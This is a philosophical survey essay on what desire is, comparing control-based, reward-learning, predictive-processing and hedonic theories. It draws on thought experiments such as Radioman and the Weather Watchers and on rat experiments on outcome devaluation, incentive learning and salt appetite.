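These steps need not happen in a fixed order. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that planning is simulating the results of possible actions, so that people choose ends and means together. It argues against the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people form an intention first and then work out how to carry it out. In the example, whether the woman pursues coffee at all depends partly on what the available ways of getting it would require of her.

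In this process, her desire could be either the worth that coffee has for her or the goal of getting coffee, which she adopts when she chooses.

### Whether hunger is a desire

Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, offers an account of desire that directly rivals Schroeder's. Both accounts draw on psychology and neuroscience, but Butlin sharply separates desires from basic drives such as hunger, because they influence action differently. In the control process, a desire is for a particular outcome, such as eating a roll, and affects action together with what the animal knows about getting that outcome. Hunger acts less directly, by changing what the animal finds rewarding. Butlin's evidence comes from incentive learning. In experiments reviewed in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, making rats hungry or thirsty changed how hard they worked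 for a food or drink only after they had tried it in that state.

Schroeder cannot easily draw this distinction, because hunger helps to make eating rewarding, as desires do on his theory. He claims that desires for food derive from standing desires about the state of the body, and that satisfying a derived desire is not itself rewarding. Matthen points out in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* that the reward for a hungry animal would then be the return of its blood sugar to normal some time after the meal, not the eating. Yet food and sweets clearly work as rewards for both rats and people.

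Matthen also disagrees with Butlin, and argues that hunger simply is a desire to eat. Matthen gives desire two marks, one from each family of theory. A desire motivates action just by occurring, and it makes actions that satisfy it rewarding. A hungry dog eats what is in its bowl without knowing that food will restore its energy, although it can learn to wait for a command. If a hungry visitor to a strange city finds something delicious down an obscure street, they are more likely to go that way the next time they are hungry there.

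These examples do not count strongly against Butlin. The dog has often eaten that food while hungry, so it has had many chances to learn how good the food is in that state. The visitor learns this by eating. We can separate the two views only with a hungry animal that has never eaten the food on offer while hungry, as in the incentive learning experiments. Shaw treats the desire to eat when hungry as a model of a "basic desire", one that comes over us without deliberation. Butlin can agree that hungry people usually have such a desire and deny only that the desire is the hunger itself.

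### Goals without value, and preferences without goals

Butlin separates desires from drives, and Peter Carruthers separates them from goals. In his unrevised draft *Liking versus Wanting*, Carruthers discusses the finding that "liking" (a pleasure response) and "wanting" (the motivation to get something) have distinct networks in the brain. He argues that "wantings" in this technical sense are really goals or intentions.

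His everyday example is solitaire. He decides this game will be his last, loses, and finds himself playing another. By then he is not enjoying the game, expects no pleasure from winning, and does not mind the thought of going back to work. Habit could perhaps explain the solitaire, but it does not explain all cases of "wanting" without expected liking. Habits produce familiar movements in response to cues, whereas someone with an urge for a drug will take it in an unfamiliar way if that is the only way available. An emotional impulse, like the urge to run from a bear, does not explain the elaborate planning people do to get a drug.

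Carruthers concludes that people can acquire a goal in two ways. They can imagine their options and feel some degree of pleasure or displeasure at each. Part of the brain's affective system can also activate a goal directly, without the person seeing anything good in it. In either case, the goal then guides planning.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarises part of a 2025 book, Carruthers reserves "desire" for a state that comes before intention. On his view, to desire something is to have a representation of it that includes pleasure. The pleasure represents how good the thing is for the creature, and can misrepresent it. Carruthers therefore holds that a desire can be mistaken about its object, which Arpaly and Schroeder deny. He thinks that only the resulting intention and an automatic urge to move have a world-to-mind direction of fit, meaning that the world is supposed to match them.

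By contrast, Smith's definition implies that the solitaire player wants to win, because he is disposed to do what he believes will win the game. Heyes and Dickinson's value criterion is harder to apply, because he keeps playing after the game seems to have lost its worth to him. A control-based theorist could say that winning still has some worth that he doesn't feel. Otherwise she has to choose between counting every goal as a desire and counting only the goals an agent pursues because of their worth.

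In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that the function of preferences is to help animals select actions efficiently. Animals have to allocate the same limbs and time to activities that they cannot do together, such as feeding and fleeing. A preference in Spurrett's sense ranks the available actions, given what the animal detects about its surroundings and its own body. When an animal is short of water, actions that lead to drinking rise in the ranking. Since food, water, rest and safety all compete, the ranking has to measure them in a common currency.

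A cockroach can escape predators with a simpler mechanism that involves no ranking. Hairs on its head detect a gust of air and trigger running, which works because enough of those gusts come from predators.

Spurrett regards preferences as a primitive form of desire that could have evolved before anything like belief. He points to model-free learners, whose policies rank actions in each situation without a model of what those actions lead to. He adds that such programs often get help that an animal would not, as when a chess program receives the position of every piece instead of having to recognise the pieces by sight.

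By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, a model-free rat may prefer pressing the lever to grooming, but it does not desire any outcome. It seems best to distinguish preferring an action from desiring its result, and to treat the preference as a simpler kind of control.

Even this simpler kind is a problem for the reinforcement-based account. Spurrett notes that an animal could have preferences without being able to learn, although it could not learn by reinforcement without evaluating outcomes. An insect, for example, might inherit a fixed ranking of actions and head for water whenever it is dehydrated. Schroeder would have to deny that the insect wants water, because nothing in it drives reward-based learning.

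### Prediction in place of reward

In the coffee example, the woman's choice depends on both predictions and worth, but Andy Clark argues that predictions are enough. He works within predictive processing, a theory on which the brain continually predicts its sensory input and reduces any mismatch by revising the prediction or by moving the body so that the prediction comes true. The woman's hand moves to her mug because her brain predicts the sensations of holding it, and her muscles produce them. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), Clark describes desires as webs of prior "beliefs" that shape such predictions. On his account, the same construct serves as both belief and desire, and no separate reward term has to guide the action.

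Critics ask why a creature that minimises prediction error would not stay in a dark room, where nothing would surprise it. Defenders usually reply that animals have stubborn, optimistic expectations that they will meet their bodily needs and learn new things, and a dark room soon violates these expectations. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, similarly start from the idea that some predictions take priority over others.

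In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum set out a harder objection from Colin Klein. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can make a person drink only if she doesn't abandon it each time she is thirsty without a drink. But she ought to abandon it when she learns that the tap water is contaminated. She could add an exception for contaminated water, but she would need an enormous number of exceptions to cover every case. If she has desires as well as beliefs, she can just stop wanting tap water.

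Yon and colleagues find a similar conflict in reaching. For the woman to move her hand, her brain has to weight the prediction that her hand is on the mug more heavily than the evidence that it is still by her side. But people also rely on such evidence to correct their movements as they make them. They seem to need one state for where the hand is and another for where they want it.

Junker and colleagues think that newer predictive models can meet these objections. These models score each course of action by how far it would reduce uncertainty and lead to preferred outcomes, so a creature can believe that it is in one state and prefer to be in another. But such preferences play much the same role as desires. Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive theorists can have a theory with only one kind of mental state or a complete explanation of action, but not both. If that is right, Clark's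 simpler account leaves out something necessary for control, which the newer models include as preferences.

### Desires that learn from their outcomes

Railton accepts Stalnaker's description of what desires do but also builds learning into his own account. He thinks that a desire for P has three connected parts:

1. The person has some degree of favourable feeling toward P.
2. This feeling produces an expectation that P will be satisfying or beneficial, and a matching degree of motivation to bring P about.
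3. The feeling tends to grow stronger or weaker depending on whether P turns out better or worse than expected.

In his account, belief is structured like desire, with confidence in place of favourable feeling. Belief and desire work together through what engineers call feed-forward and feedback control. Expectations guide an action in advance, and the action's results then correct the expectations.

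Railton's example is a lawyer who has long wanted to become a partner in a top firm. Her work toward it keeps disappointing her, and her desire fades. On the orthodox view, often traced to David Hume, only her beliefs have changed. She wanted a satisfying life all along, and has learned that a partnership is a poor way to get one. Railton answers with Hume's own observation that people can be fully convinced that a distant good is better than a near one and still prefer the near one. Correcting a belief about value does not always correct the desire, so desires sometimes need correcting separately. An orthodox theorist could accept this and still explain the lawyer's change by her beliefs.

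The third part of Railton's account resembles the learning rule, because a gap between expectation and result changes the expectation. It also sets him apart from Schroeder, who holds that when Juan's partner smiles, Juan's desire for approval produces a signal that changes how he dances. In Railton's account, the desire itself can change. If Juan wins his partner's approval and finds it hollow, he will come to want it less. Railton is closer to Pober, who also ties desire to expected reward, but unlike Pober, Railton makes motivation part of the definition of desire.

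A person can have the kind of desire Railton describes without ever learning from it. For example, a man who wants his grandchildren to do well after his death will not be alive to be disappointed if they don't. He can still have the disposition to learn, just as a glass can be fragile even if it never breaks.

### Thermostats

A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. If guiding events toward an outcome is enough for desire, the thermostat seems to want a warm room. Limiting the definition to living things would not help much. Heyes and Dickinson observe that people are tempted to use beliefs and desires to explain even why sunflowers turn toward light. They argue that no one can credibly take such explanations literally until scientists and philosophers specify when to reject them.

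The knowledge criterion gives a reason to reject the explanation here. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. On a cold day the thermostat will turn the air conditioner on and leave it on as the room gets colder. Like the pigeon, it does not act on any knowledge of its action's effects. It does not meet the value criterion either. Turning down the dial changes its behaviour, but only by changing the temperature at which the switch closes. The thermostat does not weigh the worth of a warm room against the price of fuel or anything else.

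Flexibility is part of the difference too. *GOALIATH* suggests that psychologists bring in desire because people, unlike the simplest of Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, do not always respond in the same way to the same stimulus. Matthen finds a similar contrast within animals. Shivering is an automatic response to a fall in body temperature, much like the thermostat's, and involves no desire. But an animal can also curl up, look for shelter or put up with the cold, and it needs desires to choose between these.

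These replies do not exclude every heating system. A controller might learn how a house responds to a boiler and a heat pump, predict the results of using each, and weigh warmth against cost. It would meet both criteria. A control-based theorist must then either accept that the controller has a very simple desire or add a requirement such as Railton's favourable feeling. Butlin has since written about agency in reinforcement learning systems, where the same choice arises.

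Predictive processing faces a more general form of the problem, because its mathematics can describe any living thing, even a birch tree, as behaving as though it had a predictive model of its surroundings. Yon and colleagues therefore distinguish animals, which have predictions about the future, from things such as viruses, which only behave in ways that reduce error.

### Where the worth of an outcome comes from

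The table of the woman's choices starts from how much coffee is worth to her and doesn't explain why it is worth anything. Schroeder can object that this explanation, with which his own theory begins, is the most important part and that control-based theorists have left it out.

Control-based theorists can reply that explaining what a desire is does not require explaining where it came from. An advertisement may make a man want a car without being one of his desires. In the accounts of Butlin, Spurrett and Carruthers, the source of an option's worth likewise helps to explain desires without being one. Butlin treats hunger as something that affects how rewarding food is, not as a desire for food. Spurrett explains preferences by evolution, which tends to preserve rankings that bring an animal enough food, water and safety to outweigh any disadvantages. For Carruthers, pleasure gives options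 their worth because it carries information about what is good for the creature.

This is a reasonable reply, but the comparison with an advertisement is not quite fair to Schroeder. Coffee is rewarding because of a lasting state of the woman herself, and a standing desire is also a lasting state of the person who has it. Railton's account relies on such a state too. For coffee to turn out less satisfying than she expected, something in her must determine how satisfying it is, and this cannot be the desire that her disappointment corrects.

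The two accounts therefore describe disappointment differently. A student who has never tasted coffee loves the smell, goes to some trouble to get a cup, finds it bitter and never seeks it again. Railton would say that she wanted to drink coffee and learned not to want it, whereas Schroeder would say that she had no intrinsic desire to drink it and only expected it to give her something she did want.

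## Imagined cases that test the definitions

Philosophers have invented stranger cases than the student who loved the smell of coffee and hated the taste, usually by removing some of the normal effects of desire and keeping the others. A theory is too permissive if it attributes a desire to someone in such a case who clearly has none, and too strict if it implies that someone has no desire when he clearly does.

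### Radioman

Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear anything, and the state consists only of this disposition. Philosophers call the character Radioman. He does what he believes will get the radio on, so by Stalnaker's definition he wants it on. Quinn thought the disposition might causally explain the act but could not make it sensible, even when turning on a radio has no downside.

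In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies turns this into an argument whose first premise is that every intrinsic desire gives a person some reason to satisfy it. Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, so he has no intrinsic desire to do so, and Quinn has already ruled out an instrumental desire. A control-based theorist could reject the first premise, as Scanlon, Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit do.

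Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, replies that Radioman does want the radios on, and seems odd only because he turns on radios as an end in itself. A man can also follow the flight of a bird for its own sake, and we explain this by saying that he wants to. Suppose a demon gives someone a disposition to be in noisy places. In a quiet room he turns on a radio, opens the window to let in the traffic, or sings loudly. Few people would object to saying that he wants noise. Radioman might protest that he detests turning on radios. Pineda-Oliva compares him to an addict who says she detests the drug while taking it. She wants the drug but also wants not to want it.

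The noise example is convincing, probably because the man has so many ways of reaching one outcome. Pineda-Oliva uses this flexibility to distinguish desires from habits, such as his own habit of pacing when the phone rings. Quinn tells us only that Radioman turns on radios when he sees that they are silent. If Radioman also hunted for batteries and knocked on neighbours' doors, he would be more like the man in the noise example. He would still have trouble meeting Heyes and Dickinson's value criterion, because radios have no value to him that could rise or fall. Radioman is therefore a problem for the simple disposition theory, but much less of a problem for theories that require goal-directed control.

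Arpaly and Schroeder can deny that Radioman wants the radios on, because their theory requires a tendency to be rewarded and he has only a disposition to act. But Pober asks, without settling the matter, about a modified Radioman whose reward system produces the right kind of signal when he turns on a radio. Suppose he still gets no pleasure from it and sees no point in it. Arpaly and Schroeder must now say that he wants the radios on, yet he seems to have no more reason to turn them on than before.

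They could reply that the signal would change him over time. He would learn which streets have radio shops and which friends leave their radios unplugged, and would eventually seem like a man with an eccentric hobby. I doubt this helps them much, because his resourcefulness would then be what makes the desire believable, and a control-based theorist can explain resourcefulness.

### The Weather Watchers

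Strawson's Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and they care a great deal about the local weather. They cannot behave in any way and have no disposition to do so. Strawson thinks they can still want the sun to shine, but this is impossible if desires are dispositions to act.

A control-based theorist may say that the Watchers would act if they could, just as a paralysed woman who wants coffee can be disposed to try to get it. But she is an agent whose body fails her, and the Watchers were never agents. Strawson holds that the conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning a non-agent into an agent. Milligan (2007) defends this limit in *Whimsical Desires* by noting that he is disposed to applaud at the end of a Wagner opera. A pile of the same chemicals as those in his body would applaud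 too if someone organised it into a person like him, but it has no such disposition now.

Milligan adds that the triggering conditions cannot include new beliefs about what is desirable or about which acts would work. If they could, Gandhi would have had a disposition to mass murder, because he would have killed people if he had come to think it desirable and had seen an opportunity. This is persuasive for beliefs about what is desirable, but less so for beliefs about means. A woman who wants coffee will reach behind the flour as soon as she learns that there is a tin there, and control-based theorists think desires combine with new information in just this way. Milligan would say that before she learned this, she had only a disposition to acquire a disposition, though he notes that some of Strawson's commentators regard that distinction as a quibble. Strawson's own limit is still enough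 to exclude the Watchers, because they lack more than information.

The control-based theorist can still say that the Watchers merely wish for sun. This protects the definition, but the Watchers' attitude seems to differ from desire only in lacking a connection with action. Whether desire requires that connection is the question in dispute.

On Schroeder's theory, the Watchers want sunshine if it produces a signal in them that strengthens whatever habits of thought came before it, such as attending to the western horizon. Otherwise they don't want it, however happy it makes them. Strawson doesn't say whether sunshine has this effect. The Watchers' happiness is probably why most readers credit them with desires.

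### Wanting something to happen without one's help

Some desires are for things that a person would spoil by trying to bring them about. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, calls them "self-passive". A woman may want a committee to choose her without her needing to do anything, or want her daughter to pass her exams on her own. If wanting something involves a disposition to bring it about, acting on that disposition would prevent her from getting what she wants. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, gives the similar example of a mother who wants her child to apologise without her prompting.

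The mother isn't a serious problem for control-based accounts, because her desire guides what she does. She may bite her tongue, leave the room, or signal to the father to keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a harder case, in which someone wants a committee to decide in his favour regardless of what he does. Restraint won't help him get what he wants either. One reply is that he still has dispositions to act, though a reasonable person is unlikely to act on them. Another is that his attitude is a wish rather than a desire.

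Milligan has a good example against dismissing such attitudes as wishes. A man's best friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H2O. The man wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the paper, he wants Torter to be H2O. The planet doesn't interest him and he can do nothing about its chemistry, but the desire has what Milligan calls a "borrowed seriousness" because he cares about his friend. A control-based theorist can reply that the desire about Torter derives from his concern for his friend, which guides many of his actions. She would then have to accept that some desires guide no action themselves and count as desires because of their connection with others that do.

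This case is easier for reinforcement-based theorists to handle. The committee's letter can produce a reward signal whether or not the candidate did anything to earn it. The signal may reinforce only something trivial, such as opening the post, but the definition does not require the learning to be useful.

### Marge and Homer

Marge has never tasted frog legs, and the thought of eating them disgusts her. When her host serves them at a dinner party, she tries them out of politeness, loves them, and later orders them on other occasions. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet.

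Pober uses this pair against Arpaly and Schroeder. Under the learning rule, Marge expected no reward and received some, while Homer expected a reward and received none. If desires depend on what is rewarding when it arrives, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood. Pober thinks both conclusions are quite wrong. On his own theory, Homer wanted the bar until he tasted it, and Marge began to want frog legs after the party. Control-based theorists can agree, since Marge's wish not to upset her host guided her at the party.

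Arpaly and Schroeder can reply, as Pober acknowledges, that people are often wrong about what they want. Perhaps Marge wanted things that taste like chicken and did not know that frog legs do. Homer wanted a certain taste and falsely believed the bar would provide it. Schroeder thinks it is "no great innovation" to discover unsuspected desires.

This account of Homer is quite natural. He wanted that taste and was wrong about where to find it. But he also seems to have wanted the bar, and Arpaly and Schroeder can explain this second desire as the result of the first combined with his false belief.

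Marge's case is more difficult. Suppose that frog legs taste like nothing she has ever eaten. The reward theorist then has to describe her earlier desire in some other way, perhaps as a desire for a flavour she could not have imagined. Roughley makes a related point about theories that define desire by a disposition to feel pleasure. We may be disposed to enjoy experiences possible only on Alpha Centauri, but we have no concept of them, so no one would say we want them. It seems more accurate to say that frog legs suited Marge's palate before she wanted them.

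### An agent that has stopped learning

Suppose a woman loses her capacity to learn from reward but keeps everything she already knows, including how much coffee is worth to her when she is tired or ill. She can still see where she is and work out what to do. She walks to a café, tries another when the first is shut, and stops looking once she has a cup of coffee. Many trained neural networks are similar, because they no longer learn while people are using them.

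Control-based theories give no reason to doubt that she wants coffee, except for Railton's, which makes a tendency to learn from disappointment part of desire itself. For Arpaly and Schroeder, if nothing triggers reward learning in her any longer, then nothing is a reward for her and she has no intrinsic desires. Pober's theory has the same difficulty, because he identifies a desire with a state that responds to cues by producing learning signals.

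Their answer may depend on where the fault lies. Her brain may still produce the signal when she drinks coffee, but the damage stops the signal from changing her later behaviour. Schroeder could then say that it is still a reward signal because its normal role is to drive learning, just as an alarm is still an alarm after someone cuts the wire to the bell. He could not say this if her brain no longer produced the signal.

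Schroeder could say that the case is impossible for human beings. In his model of the brain, the signal that drives learning also helps to select movements, so a woman without it would not set off for the café. That may be true, but if an agent's designers have separated the two functions, he has to accept that the agent wants nothing, although it pursues the same outcomes as it did the day before. I think this case damages the reinforcement-based account the most, because the agent has lost its ability to improve, and wanting something does not seem to require getting better at obtaining it.

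### Pleasure as a third candidate

Smithies thinks that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in what you imagine when you imagine having it, or displeasure in what you imagine when you imagine not having it. He doesn't think that motivation or learning makes a state a desire. Strawson's version of the theory refers instead to the pleasure a person would feel on believing that she has what she wants. Smithies changes this because of people like Charlotte, who wants to see a game of bossaball again but likes the idea only while she is unsure whether she ever will. She loses interest as soon as she believes that she will, or that she won't. She still enjoys imagining the game, so Smithies's theory counts her as wanting to see it.

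He argues that his theory explains how people know what they want. You can find out whether you want another glass of wine by imagining having one and noticing how you feel, but to find out whether someone else wants one, you would have to ask them or watch what they do. The theory also explains why Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, since the thought of doing so doesn't please him.

Smithies adds a case from David Lewis. A madman holds his hand over a flame and feels the same awful pain anyone would, but because he is wired abnormally, the pain moves him to keep his hand there. Smithies thinks the madman plainly wants the pain to stop, but a simple disposition theory implies that he wants it to continue.

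Applied to the other cases, Smithies's theory gives answers that many people will find natural.

| Does this person want the thing in question? | Control-based account | Schroeder's account | Hedonic theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioman (radios on) | Yes, if a disposition is enough | No | No |
| Modified Radioman (radios on) | Yes, if a disposition is enough | Yes | No |
| Weather Watchers (sunshine) | No | Only if they learn from reward | Yes |
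| Marge before the party (frog legs) | No | Yes, under some description | No |
| Homer before the first bite (the bar) | Yes | Not for its own sake | Yes |
| The woman who can't learn (coffee) | Yes | No, if the signal is gone | Yes, if she enjoys the thought |

The view that desire requires pleasure has more trouble with everyday wants. Roughley points out that most things people want are means to other things. His character Jock wants to be healthy and therefore takes cold showers, which he may never come to enjoy. Smithies replies that people can take pleasure in something as a means, and that someone who takes none does not really want it. He likewise says that a person who does his duty without any pleasure in the thought of it does not really want to do it, and acts only because he believes he should. A drawback of this reply is that it implies much deliberate action does not come from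 desire.

People also enjoy imagining things that would horrify them in reality. Smithies says that someone watching a horror film enjoys the imagining, not what she imagines. But Smithies accepts that a man who likes the fantasy of leaving his family to live in the woods has some desire to do it, though a weak one.

Schroeder objects to hedonic theories of desire because mild depression seems to dull pleasure more than desire. Smithies can answer with the case of Barbara, who is too depressed to enjoy the game but asks the bartender to leave it on. She is still disposed to feel pleasure, but her depression stops her from feeling it. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also defends hedonic theories and thinks Schroeder overlooked the best of them. Moritz Schlick explained action by the pleasure a person now takes in a prospect, which need not be the prospect of her own future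 pleasure.

Roughley's strongest objection extends Strawson's story by supposing that the Weather Watchers lose their feelings as well. These Disaffected Weather Watchers still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. Strawson warned against treating what is typical of human beings as essential to desire, and Roughley thinks Strawson does this with pleasure. For Roughley, wanting is the attitude that someone expresses by saying "Let it be the case that …", and both action and pleasure are only typical symptoms of it. He concedes that we might not call the attitude alone "wanting" in the everyday sense. I would hesitate too, because it is hard to say how setting such a standard differs from merely sorting the weather into two types.

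### What intuitions can settle

Someone who treats desire as a natural kind can accept a few surprising verdicts, because they use scientific findings to settle what everyday judgements leave open. Pober thinks everyday judgements leave his dispute with Arpaly and Schroeder open. Intuitions about Marge and Homer favour expectation, but he says they are "not necessarily decisive".

This defence works only if there is good independent evidence that the reward system causes what we ordinarily attribute to desire. Without such evidence, any theorist could dismiss any counterexample in the same way. The defence also applies less clearly to imaginary species. Pober identifies desires with states of the reward system only in species that have the relevant kind of brain, so facts about human dopamine would not settle what a Weather Watcher wants.

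Most people will probably say that the Weather Watchers want sunshine, though they cannot act, and that the woman who can't learn wants coffee. Each lacks one of the usual features of desire but has most of the others. We hesitate over Radioman, who has only the disposition to act, and over the Disaffected Watchers, who have neither action nor feeling. A holistic theorist would predict this pattern, but it could also mean that people are judging by resemblance to ordinary cases, without knowing what desire is.

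Another possibility is that "desire" names two states. Pineda-Oliva says that loving chocolate is a liking rather than a desire, and that the liking makes a person prone to form desires to eat chocolate. Each desire ends when she has eaten some, but the liking remains. This liking is close to what Schroeder calls a standing desire. If we accept the distinction, Marge had the makings of a liking for frog legs before the party and a desire for them only afterwards, which leaves little to argue about in her case.

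Ordinary speech gives this some support. Roughley notes that we sometimes say a man didn't "really want" something because he got no pleasure from having it, and sometimes because he wouldn't do what it took to get it. Roughley doesn't take "really" literally in either case, and treats pleasure and motivation as symptoms of one attitude. Speech alone cannot show whether he is right. In Homer's case, what the bar was worth and what he expected of it differed only until the first bite. To find out whether they belong to separate states, experimenters would have to change one in a real animal and see whether the other stayed the same.

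## Experiments on animal and human behaviour

Psychologists can use outcome devaluation to make a food worth less than a rat expects, and maintain that difference throughout a test. Whether the rat still works for the devalued food can show whether it was pursuing the food at all.

### Devaluation and long practice

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and got the other whether or not they pressed. The researchers then gave an experimental group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Next, they tested both groups in extinction, meaning that the rats could press the lever but got no food. The experimental group pressed less than the control group, whether the two foods had come on separate days or had alternated within each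 session.

The control group rules out the possibility that an aversion to any food would make a rat press less. Later tests, in which pressing produced food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Because the rats were tested in extinction, pressing produced no food, so they could not have learned during the test that its outcome was now unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food, which a purely model-free rat cannot do.

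Practice can remove this flexibility. In 1982 Adams trained some rats to press a lever for food 100 times and others 500 times, and then devalued the food. The rats with less practice pressed less than before, but those with more practice pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. Psychologists call such pressing a habit, and Heyes and Dickinson would not explain it by a desire for the food. Schroeder can agree that such a desire doesn't explain it, though his reason would be that the food no longer rewards the rat.

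Long practice does not always make behaviour habitual. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats trained to press a lever for alcohol pressed less in extinction if they had just had alcohol than if they had just had sugar solution, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, mention rats that could choose between responses during training and stayed goal-directed even after extensive practice. Researchers therefore need a devaluation test, not just a count of presses, to tell whether behaviour is habitual.

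### Incentive learning

Illness can make a food unappealing for a long time, whereas hunger changes a food's value several times a day. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Bernard Balleine found that rats do not automatically take their own hunger into account. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then fed one group until it was full and kept another group hungry. In extinction, when pressing no longer produced food, the two groups pressed equally often. When pressing produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. Rats that had instead learned to press while full did not press more when they were hungry, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

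*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes a similar finding by Dickinson and Balleine about thirst. Hungry rats learned that a lever gave them sugar water and a chain gave them food pellets. When they were later tested thirsty, with neither device working, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats had first been given sugar water and pellets while thirsty, without a lever or chain, and in the test they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Rats that had the same early sessions while hungry showed no such preference, so the preference depended on having drunk sugar water while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine concluded in 1994 that hunger and thirst affect the worth of a goal only through incentive learning.

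Butlin uses these results to argue that hunger is not a desire to eat, which is one of his reasons for separating drives from desires. A rat with a full stomach keeps working for food until it learns, by eating, that the food is now worth less. If hunger were a desire to eat, filling the rat's stomach should remove the desire, and the rat should stop working for food.

Schroeder could reply that the full rat has no intrinsic desire for the food and that an out-of-date expectation moves it. This reply is consistent but awkward, because the rat's pressing depends on what the lever produces and how good the rat takes that outcome to be, which is how people normally act on a desire. Pober has a better answer because he identifies desire with expected reward. He can say that hunger helps determine how rewarding the food is when it arrives, that the desire is the expectation, and that eating makes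 the two match. Butlin's distinction between drive and desire would then be a distinction between two parts of the reward system, and would count against Schroeder's version of the reward theory but not Pober's.

Another of Balleine's findings poses a problem for all of these theories. His rats had to push open a flap to reach the food tray. The full rats pressed the lever often but did not go through the flap. Rats that had learned while full and were now hungry pressed slowly but went through the flap often. Hunger affected flap-pushing directly, but it affected lever-pressing only through experience. This gives some support to Matthen's view that hunger is itself a desire to eat, since hunger moved the rats to act when they were close to the food, without any new learning. Butlin could answer that pushing the flap is a conditioned reaction to the nearness of food, not an action the rat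 chooses for its results.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, tested whether distance from the food was what mattered. They removed the need to push a flap and trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Immediately after one session with sugar solution as the reward, half the rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In extinction the next day, the two groups performed the early action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the late action less. In a second experiment, every rat received the immediate injection, then half tasted the sugar again and half got water. Tasting the sugar reduced the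 early action but had no effect on the late one.

Robert Rescorla found that a single bout of illness could reduce lever pressing and chain pulling even when the animals had not retasted the food. Balleine and colleagues point out that his apparatus had no flap, so pressing and pulling came right before the food. If they are right, there is no single answer to whether Balleine's full rat wanted to eat, because it behaved at the lever as though the food were good and, a few steps later, as though it were not.

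### The salt experiment

A rat can sometimes revalue an outcome that it has never enjoyed. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats with levers that slid into the cage, each with its own sound. After the salt lever appeared, a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A sweet solution followed the sugar lever, and nothing followed a control lever. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall, but they approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

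After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. As soon as the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and went on ignoring the control lever. Several days later, when the rats had regained their salt balance, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test day.

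A rat that relied only on stored values would have stayed by the far wall. Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a model of incentive salience, the pull that a cue exerts. If we ignore later rewards, the pull is *r* + log *k*, where *r* is what the animal has learned about the cue and *k* reflects the present state of its body and brain. When the animal is in the same state as during learning, *k* is 1 and log *k* is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and the lack of salt raises *k* to 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the pull becomes −2 + 3 = 1, and the rat approaches.

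With the same *k*, however, the control lever's value would also rise from 0 to 3, yet the rats ignored that lever. The change in *k* must therefore be specific to salt, and the rat must know which lever is followed by salt. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, make the general point that the lever must bring to mind what is coming, not merely how bad it used to be. They consider this a simple kind of model-based prediction. This prediction is still not enough, because the rats had only unpleasant memories of intense saltiness. Some process in the rat must also work out what saltiness is worth in its new condition.

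Balleine's rats failed to do this with food and water. The two kinds of experiment differ in several ways that might explain why, and Robinson and Berridge emphasise the distinctive cue. In their view, a rat deciding whether to press for food relies on its memory of how good the food was, which only new experience can change, whereas a cue such as the salt lever lets the state of the body affect motivation directly.

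*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* gives more weight to time and distance. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as it withdrew, without the rat having to do anything. Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to the tray and open a flap. The essay proposes that rats have innate circuits that respond to their bodily needs, but that these circuits receive only predictions about what is just about to happen. On this account, the expectation of food or drink at the lever is too weak to activate them.

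The second explanation seems better because it also covers the flap and the two-action chain, where ordinary food and sugar gave results like those for salt once they were close enough. Animals may also have evolved a special response to salt, since a lack of it can kill. The contrast between cues and actions is less sharp than it looks. Robinson and Berridge cite older work in which rats that were short of salt immediately began pressing more on a lever that had produced it. The lever was both a sign of salt and the way to get it, so either role could explain the pressing.

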